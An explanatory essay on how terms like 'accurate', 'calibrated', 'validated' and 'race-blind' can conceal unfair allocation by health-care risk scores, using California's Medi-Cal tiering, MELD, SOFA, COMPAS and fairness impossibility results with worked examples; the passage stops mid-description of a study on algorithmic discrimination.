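# How statistical language can hide bias in risk scores that allocate health care

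## Risk scores that ration care and the two meanings of bias

A risk score is a number that a hospital, insurer or public programme computes from a patient's data to predict an outcome, and then uses to rank or select patients. Such scores help decide who gets a donated liver, who gets a ventilator when there are too few, and who gets regular calls from a nurse. Their makers judge them mainly by how closely the predictions match what later happened. Patients, researchers and regulators also ask whether the scores treat groups justly. These people all use the word "bias", but often to mean different things, so a score that its makers have in good faith found to be unbiased can look plainly biased to the patients it is used to rank.

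### From an insurance claim to a phone call

An imaginary patient can illustrate how a real scoring system in California works. She is 58, has diabetes and heart failure, and is insured through Medi-Cal, the state's public programme for people on low incomes. Whenever she sees a doctor, fills a prescription or goes into hospital, the provider submits a claim, which is a bill listing the problem and the treatment. Once a month, the state's software uses her claims history to estimate the probability of five outcomes in the coming year: a physical-health crisis, a mental-health or drug crisis, missed physical care, missed mental-health care, and the loss of stable housing.

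Each probability has a threshold, and the programme selects patients who score at or above it. Suppose the threshold for a physical-health crisis is 0.40 and she scores 0.39. Reaching any one of the five thresholds would have put her in the high-risk tier, but she reaches none and is placed in the tier below. From 1 January 2027, health plans must use these tiers to decide whom to contact first and to connect members to services, according to *Submission Instructions for PHM Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering (RSST) Implementation Plans* (2026), a notice from the state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS). A neighbour who scores 0.41 is placed in the high-risk tier, ahead of her, though no doctor could tell the two apart by examining them.

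DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes where the 0.39 comes from in more detail than most makers of such scores give.

The developers began with inputs, the patient data a model uses to make its prediction. These include age, diagnoses, the number of past hospital stays and events such as a change of health plan. Claims can take months to arrive, so the developers used only data that would have been on file on the day of each prediction.

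Next they chose a label, the recorded outcome they would train the model to predict. For the physical-health model, an adult got a 1 if at least one event from a list happened in the following twelve months, and a 0 otherwise. The list includes hospital admissions, emergency visits and death. About 8% of adults got a 1. The share of a group that has the outcome is called the base rate, and for a mental-health or drug crisis it was about 1%.

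Training means adjusting the model until its predictions for past patients match their labels as closely as possible. A flexible model can do this by more or less memorising the past, so developers hold some data back for testing. California's team trained its final models on predictions dated January 2019 to January 2021 and tested them on predictions dated January 2022 to January 2023. They left an eleven-month gap so that no outcome from the training period could leak into the test. This kind of test measures how well a model predicts its label in months outside the training data, but not whether the label was the right one to choose.

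That matters because developers often use a proxy label, which stands in for what the decision is really about, such as cost in place of illness. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give the example of a model that steers cancer screening towards groups with high cancer rates. The records contain cancer diagnoses, which do not necessarily reflect how many people have cancer. Affluent people have more tests and so get more diagnoses of some cancers, and the model could send even more screening to the people who already get the most.

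The developers set the thresholds last, based on capacity rather than medical criteria. The state wanted no more than about 10% of Medi-Cal members in the high-risk tier, because health plans could handle roughly that many. With more nurses, the thresholds would be lower. The tier included only 23% of the adults who went on to have any of the outcomes in the five models, so most of them fell below the thresholds, like the woman with 0.39. About four in seven of the adults in the tier had one of the outcomes. DHCS treats the choice of thresholds as a policy decision, "just as impactful as the model design itself".

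### Why a pocket-calculator formula belongs here

None of this depends on sophisticated machine learning. California's team tried logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. They also tried boosted trees, a method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The boosted trees performed better, and the adult physical-health model now consists of 1,210 trees. But a regression model would have had the same label, and its thresholds would have reflected the same capacity limit.

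Liver transplantation offers a much simpler case. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, ranks patients on the American waiting list by how urgently they need a transplant. The original version needs three blood tests:

MELD = 10 × [0.957 ln(creatinine) + 0.378 ln(bilirubin) + 1.120 ln(INR) + 0.643]

Creatinine reflects how well the kidneys work, bilirubin how well the liver clears waste, and INR how slowly the blood clots. A patient with a creatinine of 1.5, a bilirubin of 3.0 (both in milligrams per decilitre) and an INR of 1.8 scores 21. If a suitable liver becomes available and another matching patient scores 22, the patient with 21 waits. Later versions add more inputs, but anyone can still calculate the score by hand.

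Point scores, which add up whole numbers, are simpler still. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, gives zero to four points for the state of each of six organ systems. It was not trained on a label. Intensive-care specialists agreed on the points in the 1990s to describe how ill a patient was, and SOFA became a forecast only when hospitals began to read a high total to mean that the patient would probably die. Even an age limit works like a score with one input. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* groups age cut-offs, risk scores and artificial intelligence together as clinical algorithms, which seems right. A short formula is easier to inspect than 1,210 trees, but it is just as vulnerable to a badly chosen outcome.

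### What the scores allocate

Care-management programmes give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, cites industry estimates that commercial scores of the kind used to select patients for these programmes are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. A patient's place in the queue for a donor liver depends heavily on MELD. *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity*, an article from the AFT, an American union of teachers and health workers, reports that SOFA helped to allocate ventilators in intensive care during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some state Medicaid programmes use a formula, based on an assessment of a disabled person, to set how many hours of home care the state will pay for. Some private Medicare insurers use software to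 forecast how long a patient will need a nursing home after leaving hospital, and the forecast can affect how many days they fund.

In all of these cases care is scarce, which changes what a patient wants from a prediction. Somebody deciding whether to take a statin wants an accurate estimate of their heart risk, since an overestimate could mean years of needless pills. Somebody waiting for a liver wants a high score, whether or not it is accurate. Paulus and Kent call predictions "polar" when one end of the scale is always better for the patient, and they argue that fairness, as distinct from accuracy, is an issue only for polar predictions. Some predictions are polar in only some of their uses. Doctors have used the same estimate of kidney function to set drug doses, where the patient wants accuracy, and to place people on the transplant list, where a worse result helps.

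Scarcity also changes what a threshold means. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, discusses lung-cancer scans, for which one recommended threshold is a 2% risk. In principle, a scan's benefits at that threshold equal its harms and costs, so a person just below it loses almost nothing by going without. When care is rationed, the threshold depends instead on how many places there are. The woman with a score of 0.39 might gain just as much from a nurse's call as her neighbour with 0.41, but she misses that whole benefit because the places ran out.

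### Two meanings of bias

A statistician who calls an estimate biased means that it is wrong in a consistent direction. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) gives the usual definition, which is the expected value of the estimate minus the true value:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

Errors that cancel out on average do not count as statistical bias. The definition also requires stating what the score is meant to estimate, because error is the difference between the score and that quantity.

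In ordinary social use, bias means unjust disadvantage to a group. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) similarly separates statistical bias, which includes unrepresentative samples and faulty measurement, from societal bias, which refers to objectionable social arrangements that even perfect data would record.

A risk score can be free of statistical bias and still allocate care unfairly, as a hypothetical example shows. Two towns each have a hundred patients with equally severe heart failure. The first town has a clinic, and each patient there receives $10,000 of care a year. The second is two hours from the nearest doctor, so its patients skip appointments and receive only $7,000 each. A score correctly predicts that each patient's care will cost the same next year, so its statistical bias as an estimate of cost is zero in both towns. The insurer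 then offers a nurse to everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more. Every patient in the first town qualifies and none in the second does, although the second town's patients are just as ill and already get less care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found a real pattern of this kind between Black and White patients in a widely used commercial score.

The reverse can happen too. A score that overstates everyone's cost by a tenth is statistically biased, but if the insurer chooses the hundred people with the highest scores, it chooses the same hundred it would have chosen without the bias.

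One reply is that the two-town score is statistically biased after all, once we say that it was meant to estimate illness. This is correct and useful, because it turns a complaint about injustice into something an analyst can measure. Much of the argument over any particular score is about which quantity its makers should be responsible for estimating.

But the reply does not cover every case. Even a ventilator score that predicted survival perfectly, from perfect records, would rank people from poor districts lower on average, because poverty and poor housing shorten lives. There would be no measurement error to correct. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) argues more generally that an algorithm can reproduce an injustice accurately and so reinforce it. Whether the hospital should still follow such a score is a moral question that cannot be settled by collecting better data.

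The social meaning is also difficult to apply, because a gap between groups counts as bias only if it is unjust. Coots and colleagues point out that if one group faces more lung cancer, a sound screening rule will select more of its members, and forcing the rates to be equal would mean scanning some people who stand to lose from it and passing over others who stand to gain. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* includes this requirement in its proposed definition, which counts an effect as bias only if people consider it unjustified. Anyone who alleges bias in the social sense therefore has to argue that the gap is unjust as well as measure it.

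### Need, risk and expected benefit

It was easy to see who had been wronged in the two towns because everyone was equally ill and a nurse would presumably have helped them all equally. Real patients differ in at least three ways that a single score tends to obscure.

Need is how much a person's state of health calls for care. Risk is the probability that a named outcome will happen to that person within a named period. Expected benefit is how much better the person can expect to do with the care than without it. If the outcome is a hospital admission, the benefit is the risk without the programme minus the risk with it. Here are three more imaginary patients, all candidates for one place with a nurse:

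| Patient | Risk of admission without the nurse | Risk with the nurse | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer, already under close care | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Heart failure, often mixes up the pills | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Crippling arthritis, rarely sees a doctor | 5% | 4% | 1 point |

Ranking by risk gives the place to the cancer patient, while ranking by benefit gives it to the patient with the pills. The patient with arthritis is in pain every day but ranks last either way, because the table counts only admissions. If it counted pain, that patient might have the most to gain. Benefit, like statistical bias, depends on what someone chose to measure.

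Most programmes say they want to help the people who will benefit most, but most of their scores predict risk. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that this assumes the people with the greatest needs will benefit the most. The assumption is convenient because benefit is hard to estimate. Nobody can observe the same patient over the same year both with and without the programme. Even the risk recorded in the data depends on the care people happened to get. Mitchell and colleagues note that prediction systems usually model what happens under one decision and treat the result of the alternative as known.

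Some scores are designed to predict benefit. For lung screening, some models predict who will get cancer, and another predicts how many years of life a scan would add. MELD ranks liver patients by how urgently they need a transplant, whereas the United Kingdom's scheme ranks many of its patients by how much longer they are expected to live with a transplant than without one. Two of California's five adult models come closer to measuring need. They predict who will miss recommended care, on the reasoning that people who seldom use services look low-risk in their claims. At the thresholds the state chose, those two models account for a large share of the adults in the high-risk tier.

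## What "accurate", "calibrated" and "race-blind" leave unsaid

A hospital that buys a risk score usually gets a short document describing it. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed twelve of these documents from Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software. They covered Epic's most widely adopted models, which predict outcomes such as sepsis, falls and unplanned readmission. All twelve gave the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients. Only four reported performance by subgroup, and none included a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. Epic added some detail after seeing a draft of the study. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), federal rules have required certified software to show users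 31 facts about each predictive tool since January 2025, but a rule finalised in October 2026 removes that requirement.

Buyers therefore depend on the phrases the developer chooses to print. Six recur often, and all six can be true of a score that sends care to the wrong people.

### Accurate

In its plainest sense, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns that this measure is misleading when the outcome is rare. About 1% of adults in California's Medi-Cal data had a mental-health or drug crisis within a year, so a model that predicted no crisis for anyone would be about 99% accurate but would not identify anyone to help.

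Developers mostly report the AUC instead, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one patient at random who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the first has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(score of patient with the outcome > score of patient without it)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculate an AUC of 0.91 for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. This means that when a woman with a malignant tumour was paired with a woman with a benign one, the woman with the malignant tumour had the higher score in about nine of ten pairs.

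Only the order of the scores affects the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although a surgeon using the usual 10% threshold would then advise against advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer. They conclude that no AUC is high enough by itself to make a model useful.

When care is rationed, the order of patients' scores matters most, so an error that shrinks every score by the same proportion does no harm. But suppose an error divides only rural patients' scores by 100. The AUC for each group stays the same, because it depends only on how patients are ranked within that group. Yet nearly every rural patient drops to the bottom of the queue, where rural and urban patients are ranked together.

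The AUC also averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. A buyer needs to know the miss rate at the threshold the programme will apply. Only five of Epic's twelve documents included the sensitivity, which is 100% minus the miss rate.

### Unbiased

"Calibrated" often means that the average prediction matches the average outcome, which is a weak test. A model that gives every patient a 25% risk passes if a quarter of them fall ill. A model that overstates every urban patient's risk by five percentage points and understates every rural patient's by five also passes if the two groups are the same size.

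Specialists in educational and psychological testing define "unbiased" more strictly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that they call a test "free from predictive bias" if a given score implies the same likelihood of the outcome in every group, which is calibration across groups. So "unbiased" can mean the same as "calibrated" or something much weaker, and the reader has to ask whose errors the developer averaged.

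### Calibrated

Call the score R and the outcome Y. A score is calibrated across groups A and B if, at every value of R,

E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B]

Here E stands for the average, and the vertical bar means "among people with". If Y is a yes-or-no outcome, the equation requires that among patients who score 0.3, for example, the same share of each group has the outcome. Many definitions add that this share must be 30%, so that the score is also correct as a probability. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that without this requirement, a score equal to one minus the true risk would count as calibrated, even though it ranks the sickest people last.

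Calibration is worth having. If a score of 0.3 meant a 30% risk for men and a 50% risk for women, a careful doctor would have to treat men and women with the same score differently. But a claim of calibration is meaningless until someone specifies the outcome, Y in the equation. The commercial score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was calibrated between Black and White patients for cost but not for illness.

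Even when a score predicts the right outcome, it can be calibrated because it leaves out information. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants and scores everyone by postcode alone. If Black and White people within each postcode default equally often, the score is calibrated, and the bank can use it to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. An insurer could likewise score each patient by the average risk of illness in their postcode. A very sick person in a healthy district would get a low score, but the scores would still pass a calibration check.

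*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that ordinary training for accuracy often produces calibration by group as a by-product, so calibration doesn't show that a developer worked hard at fairness.

### One score, two groups

Here is an invented score with only two values, "high" and "low". In both groups, 60% of "high" patients and 10% of "low" patients need the care on offer.

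| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People in need | 300 | 200 |
| Scored "high" | 400, of whom 240 in need | 200, of whom 120 in need |
| Scored "low" | 600, of whom 60 in need | 800, of whom 80 in need |

The score is calibrated for need itself rather than a proxy, and the programme selects everyone who scores "high". It misses 60 of the 300 people in need in group A (20%) and 80 of the 200 in group B (40%), so someone in need is twice as likely to be left out if they belong to group B.

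The miss rate has a counterpart, the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the need whom the programme selects anyway:

miss rate = P(not selected | in need)

false positive rate = P(selected | not in need)

The false positive rate is 160 out of 700 in group A, or 23%, and 80 out of 800 in group B, or 10%. A false positive here gives someone help from a nurse that they didn't need, whereas for a defendant awaiting trial it can mean jail. So group B is worse off on both measures.

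### Why a better score would not fix it

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score usually cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups. Unequal error rates in a calibrated score therefore do not by themselves show that the developer was careless. The proof uses three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that it equals the share of people with that score who have the outcome. People in need must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who are not in need. The last two conditions are versions of equal error rates that do not require a threshold.

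The two groups above are enough to see why. Imagine any score that meets all three conditions, and let x be the average score of people in need and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of people in need, because a hundred people who score 0.6 include sixty in need, and so on up and down the scale. Therefore:

Group A: 300x + 700y = 300

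Group B: 200x + 800y = 200

The first equation gives y = 3(1 − x)/7 and the second gives y = (1 − x)/4. Both can hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means everyone in need scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. No real score predicts that well. If the two groups had the same base rate, the two equations would be identical and many imperfect scores would satisfy them.

The theorem has only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, and it applies to human judgement as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

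Chouldechova derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, using the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of selected people who have the outcome. With p as the base rate,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

The formula follows from counting people. Among N people with base rate p, the programme correctly selects N × p × (1 − miss rate). For each of them, it wrongly selects (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number wrongly selected by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate. This is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8, or 23%, for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 10%, for group B. If two groups share a PPV and a miss rate but have different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the programme makes no false positives.

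Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can still equalise one kind of error between groups, but only by doing something no better than randomising a share of the predictions. In the example, the developer could pick a quarter of group A at random and replace their scores with the group average of 30%. That is below the threshold, so group A would have 300 "high" patients, 180 of them in need, and the score would miss 120 of the group's 300 patients in need. Both groups would have a miss rate of 40%, and the score would still be calibrated. But 60 people in group A who need care would lose it, with no gain for anyone in group B.

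Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a more appealing exception. They require the score to be calibrated but only the decisions to have equal error rates, and show that both are possible if the data are informative enough. Suppose better data let the programme select 80% of the people in need in each group and only 10% of the others. In group A it would select 240 people in need and 70 others, so 77% of those selected would be in need. In group B it would select 160 people in need and 80 others, so the share would be 67%. The developer gives selected people a score of 0.77 in group A and 0.67 in group B. Both scores are correct, and a single threshold of 0.5 selects all of these people. The theorem still holds, because people in need in group A have a higher average score than those in group B. But the decisions, which are what a patient mostly cares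 about, have equal error rates.

### Which number goes in the brochure

The best-known case is COMPAS, a score used in courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups, meaning it had the same PPV. Both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending, so equal PPVs made some gap in error rates unavoidable.

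The invented care programme offers its developer a similar choice:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| Predictions that are right | 78% | 84% |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 10% |

A brochure could quote the first row and call the score equally reliable for everyone, or quote the second and claim that the score works better for group B, even though it fails that group twice as often. Neither statement would be false, and the developer might sincerely believe it had chosen the right measure. Of the twelve Epic documents, eight reported PPV and five reported sensitivity. This does not show that Epic was hiding anything, but a buyer who sees only the PPV cannot tell which patients would miss out on care.

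Some developers disclose more. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes five new models whose developers tested them on fairness measures and acknowledged that no model can satisfy every measure.

### What an unequal miss rate does not prove

Critics can also choose statistics that favour their case. A miss rate of 40% in group B against 20% in group A can sound damning even when the programme applies the same rule to everyone. In the example, the programme accepts people with a 60% chance of being in need and turns away people with a 10% chance, whichever group they belong to. It misses more of the need in group B because fewer people there are at high risk, so a larger share of the group's need is among people with a 10% chance.

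Corbett-Davies and Goel make the general argument that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they will usually differ between groups even if the estimates are excellent and everyone faces the same threshold. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reach a similar conclusion about performance measures more broadly. The model that works best for every group does not generally work equally well for all of them.

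Real screening data support this. Coots and colleagues applied a 2% threshold to a lung-cancer model and found that it missed 10% of Black people with the disease, 13% of White people, 28% of Asian people and 44% of Hispanic people. Missing about 15% of cases in every group would mean scanning Hispanic people from a risk of 1.1% and Black people only from 2.3%. A Black patient with a risk of 2.2% would lose a scan expected to help, and a Hispanic patient with a risk of 1.2% would get one expected to do more harm than good. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a diabetes example in which the miss rate at a common threshold is 1.7% for White patients and less than 0.1% for Asian patients. It would be odd to conclude that the threshold discriminates against White people.

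Error rates can also become equal because predictions for one group get worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel took data on COMPAS defendants and made the predictions for Black defendants steadily less informative. The false positive rates of the two races became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

I find the argument convincing as far as it goes, but it rests on two assumptions that often fail when care is rationed.

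One assumption is that a person just below the threshold loses almost nothing, which may be false when the threshold depends only on the number of places. Even so, to equalise the miss rates, the programme in the example would have to give 80 of its 600 places to "low" patients from group B instead of "high" patients from group A. Both groups would then have a miss rate of 36%, but the programme would reach 320 people in need instead of 360. The statistics show the size of that loss, but people can reasonably disagree about whether to accept it.

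The other assumption is that the score uses what anyone could reasonably know about both groups. Suppose group B's records lack a blood test that would show that 100 of its 800 "low" patients have a 60% chance of being in need. The other 700 would then have a chance of about 3%. With the test, the programme could find 60 more people in need, and group B's miss rate would fall from 40% to 10% if there were places for them. The score is calibrated with or without the test. A high miss rate might therefore come from a low base rate or from incomplete records, and an investigator has to examine the records to tell which, because the miss rate and the calibration plot can't distinguish them.

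### Validated

A validated model has been tested. Internal validation uses patients from the population that supplied the training data, and external validation uses patients from another place or a later time. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of models in clinical use, found that only 27% of them had been externally validated. The average AUC was 0.81 in development and internal validation, and 0.77 in external validation.

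Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no number of tests can settle whether a model is valid, because patients, measurements and treatments keep changing. One of their examples is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against more than 317,000 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its AUC did not steadily decline over those years, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

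Another example is a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age and health whose X-rays came from the same kind of scanner and had the same priority, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned more about how hospitals handle suspected fractures than about how fractures look on an X-ray.

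*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may mistake "validated" for approval to use a model on patients. Validation also doesn't usually test the choice of label. Fifty hospitals could confirm that a score predicts cost without testing whether cost is the right outcome to predict.

### Risk-adjusted

"Risk-adjusted" usually describes a comparison. A hospital's death rate is risk-adjusted if analysts have allowed for how ill its patients were on arrival, often by dividing the actual number of deaths by the number a model predicted. In insurance, the term can also mean that a health plan gets more money for members with higher predicted costs.

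Adjusting for differences between patients can prevent unfair comparisons. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 heart-disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in outside data. Adjustment raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the patients in the outside data were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

Statistical adjustment can also hide the bias an investigator is looking for. Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Adjusting for age, sex, the current charge and prior offences reduced this to 1.7. Whether 1.7 is the fairer figure depends partly on whether police were equally likely to arrest Black and White people for the same conduct. If they were not, the number of priors reflects some of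 that unfairness, and adjusting for it removes some of the bias from the figure.

The same thing happens with medical spending. In the earlier example of the two towns, past costs account for the whole difference in who is offered a nurse. An analyst who adjusted for those costs would remove the effect of the missing doctor and so find nothing wrong.

### Race-blind

A race-blind model, or more neutrally a race-unaware one, does not take a patient's recorded race as an input. This guarantees that two patients who match on every other input get the same score, but nothing about how differences in those inputs arose. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of literacy tests, which did not mention race but which American officials used until the 1960s to keep Black citizens from voting. They also note that nearly every commonly used input is at least partly correlated with race, so removing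 all the inputs that might stand in for race would leave very little to predict with.

Leaving race out can also make the predictions worse for some groups, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found for diabetes. Checking a model for racial bias requires data on race, even if the model itself doesn't use it. A developer who takes "race-blind" to mean never collecting that data cannot calculate miss rates by race.

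### What to ask next

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking what a model predicts and how its developers defined the label, because "the target is half the story". The other questions to ask depend on whether the developers call the model "accurate", "calibrated" or "race-blind".

| Phrase | What the developer has usually shown | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The score ranks patients well by its label | What is each group's miss rate at the threshold in use? |
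| Unbiased | The errors average out to about zero | Averaged over whom, and as an estimate of what? |
| Calibrated | The same score implies the same average outcome in each group | Which outcome, and does it also hold for a direct measure of illness? |
| Validated | The score performed acceptably on some set of test patients | Where, when and against which label? |
| Risk-adjusted | The comparison allows for certain recorded differences | Could unequal care have caused those differences? |
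| Race-blind | Race is not an input | How ill are the people of each race whom the score leaves out? |

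## Why numbers make a contested choice look neutral

A claim such as "validated" misleads only people who take it on trust. Historians and sociologists have tried to explain that trust by studying particular institutions, mainly to learn why they want formulas. Psychologists have tested it in experiments that measure how people react to formulas, mostly outside health care.

### Officials whose judgement nobody trusts

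Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to figures and fixed rules when other people do not trust their judgement. He offers this as an alternative to the common explanation that numbers gained their prestige from their success in the natural sciences. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) writes that informal judgement works best within close-knit groups. Officials who answer to strangers therefore need something those strangers can check.

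Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936, the law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. The members of Congress who oversaw this work wanted projects for their own districts, so they did not examine the calculations closely. But electricity companies and railways, which resented competition from public dams and canals, sent people to the hearings to ask how the Corps had forecast freight traffic and what interest rates it had assumed. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California, and its method of measuring benefits contradicted the Corps's. The two agencies fought in public for more than a decade. Uniform methods came to seem the only way to avoid another such fight.

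American accountants went through something similar in the 1920s and 1930s. Some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors need a professional's interpretation, but regulators wanted standard categories and largely won. Porter notes that legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading, which is also true of the calibration claims described earlier.

Porter calls the influence that rule-following experts gain "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". People let these experts work on important decisions because they assume the rules leave the experts nothing to decide.

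If a health plan's nurses choose which patients to help, the plan has to defend their judgement to everyone they turn down. It has a reason to use a score for these decisions, because it can then point to the score instead. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy note in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that public officials adopt algorithmic advice partly to justify difficult decisions.

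But Porter's evidence comes from the histories of a few institutions, and none of these examples involves a medical risk score. They explain why an agency under attack would want a formula without showing that the formula fooled anyone, and it clearly did not fool the railways.

### How the choice drops out of sight

Before training a model, someone has to turn a vague aim into an outcome that a computer can predict, a step researchers call problem formulation. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how one team did it. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at an American company, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

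A subsidiary of the company sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the team needed a substitute. Market research suggested that a credit score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team set out to predict who scored above 500. Each step was reasonable, but together they reduced "quality" to a credit score cutoff.

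Matching borrowers to the dealer most likely to accept them would have given almost everyone a chance, but it would also have catered to any prejudices the dealers already had. The cut-off would have excluded everyone scoring below 500, though it might have introduced dealers to people they would not otherwise have considered. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics, and that practical matters such as cost and available data shaped the design more than anyone's moral views did.

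The company halted the project because the model could barely distinguish between people near the cut-off. If the model had worked, a brochure could have advertised how accurately it predicted lead quality, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that "quality" had once meant something else. This was one car-finance project, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others. Replacing "who needs a nurse?" with "who will cost the most?" is the same kind of substitution.

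Even a choice that looks purely technical can affect who is selected. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes research on choosing people for tax audits. A model could predict how much tax someone had misreported, or only whether the amount exceeded a set sum. Switching between the two greatly changed who was selected.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues connect such problems to abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Abstraction makes software reusable. But they argue that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, so a developer cannot guarantee it for a tool alone.

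The developer of a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date might promise that certain thresholds will keep the racial gap in treatment below some percentage. But judges don't always follow such scores, so the real gap may be larger. If judges depart from the score more often for one race, the promise may be worthless. The same would apply to a care-management score that nurses can overrule.

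Selbst and colleagues also warn against moving a tool from one social setting to another. SOFA's move from describing illness to rationing ventilators seems a good medical example.

Their third warning is about turning fairness into a formula. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal. A measure based only on outcomes can't distinguish these cases, because she loses her job in both. A mathematical proof can show that two definitions of fairness conflict, as in the previous section, but the choice between them depends on how an error would affect people in the particular setting.

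Benjamin (2019), in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, makes a more political argument. *Science* published this commentary alongside Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the commercial care score. Benjamin imagines a modern triage tool assessing Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with what proved to be cancer. The hospital put Lacks in a segregated ward, and she later died. In Benjamin's scenario, the tool predicts cost and underestimates how much attention she needs because hospitals spend less on Black patients. Staff send her home and she dies, without anyone having to express a racist belief. Benjamin writes that such systems discriminate "behind a veneer of technical neutrality".

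Benjamin thinks neutral wording in research can also hide who is responsible. On this view, saying Black patients "are valued less" is more accurate than saying they "cost less".

Benjamin blames designers and buyers for not thinking carefully about systemic racism. Passi and Barocas's fieldwork suggests that this is only part of the problem, because a team that did think carefully about racism might still have only cost data to work with. Benjamin also does not test whether doctors or patients see these tools as neutral.

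### What the experiments found

The closest test is *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), whose eight studies are about hiring rather than health care. In the main experiment, American adults read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening gave women lower ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and half that an algorithm did.

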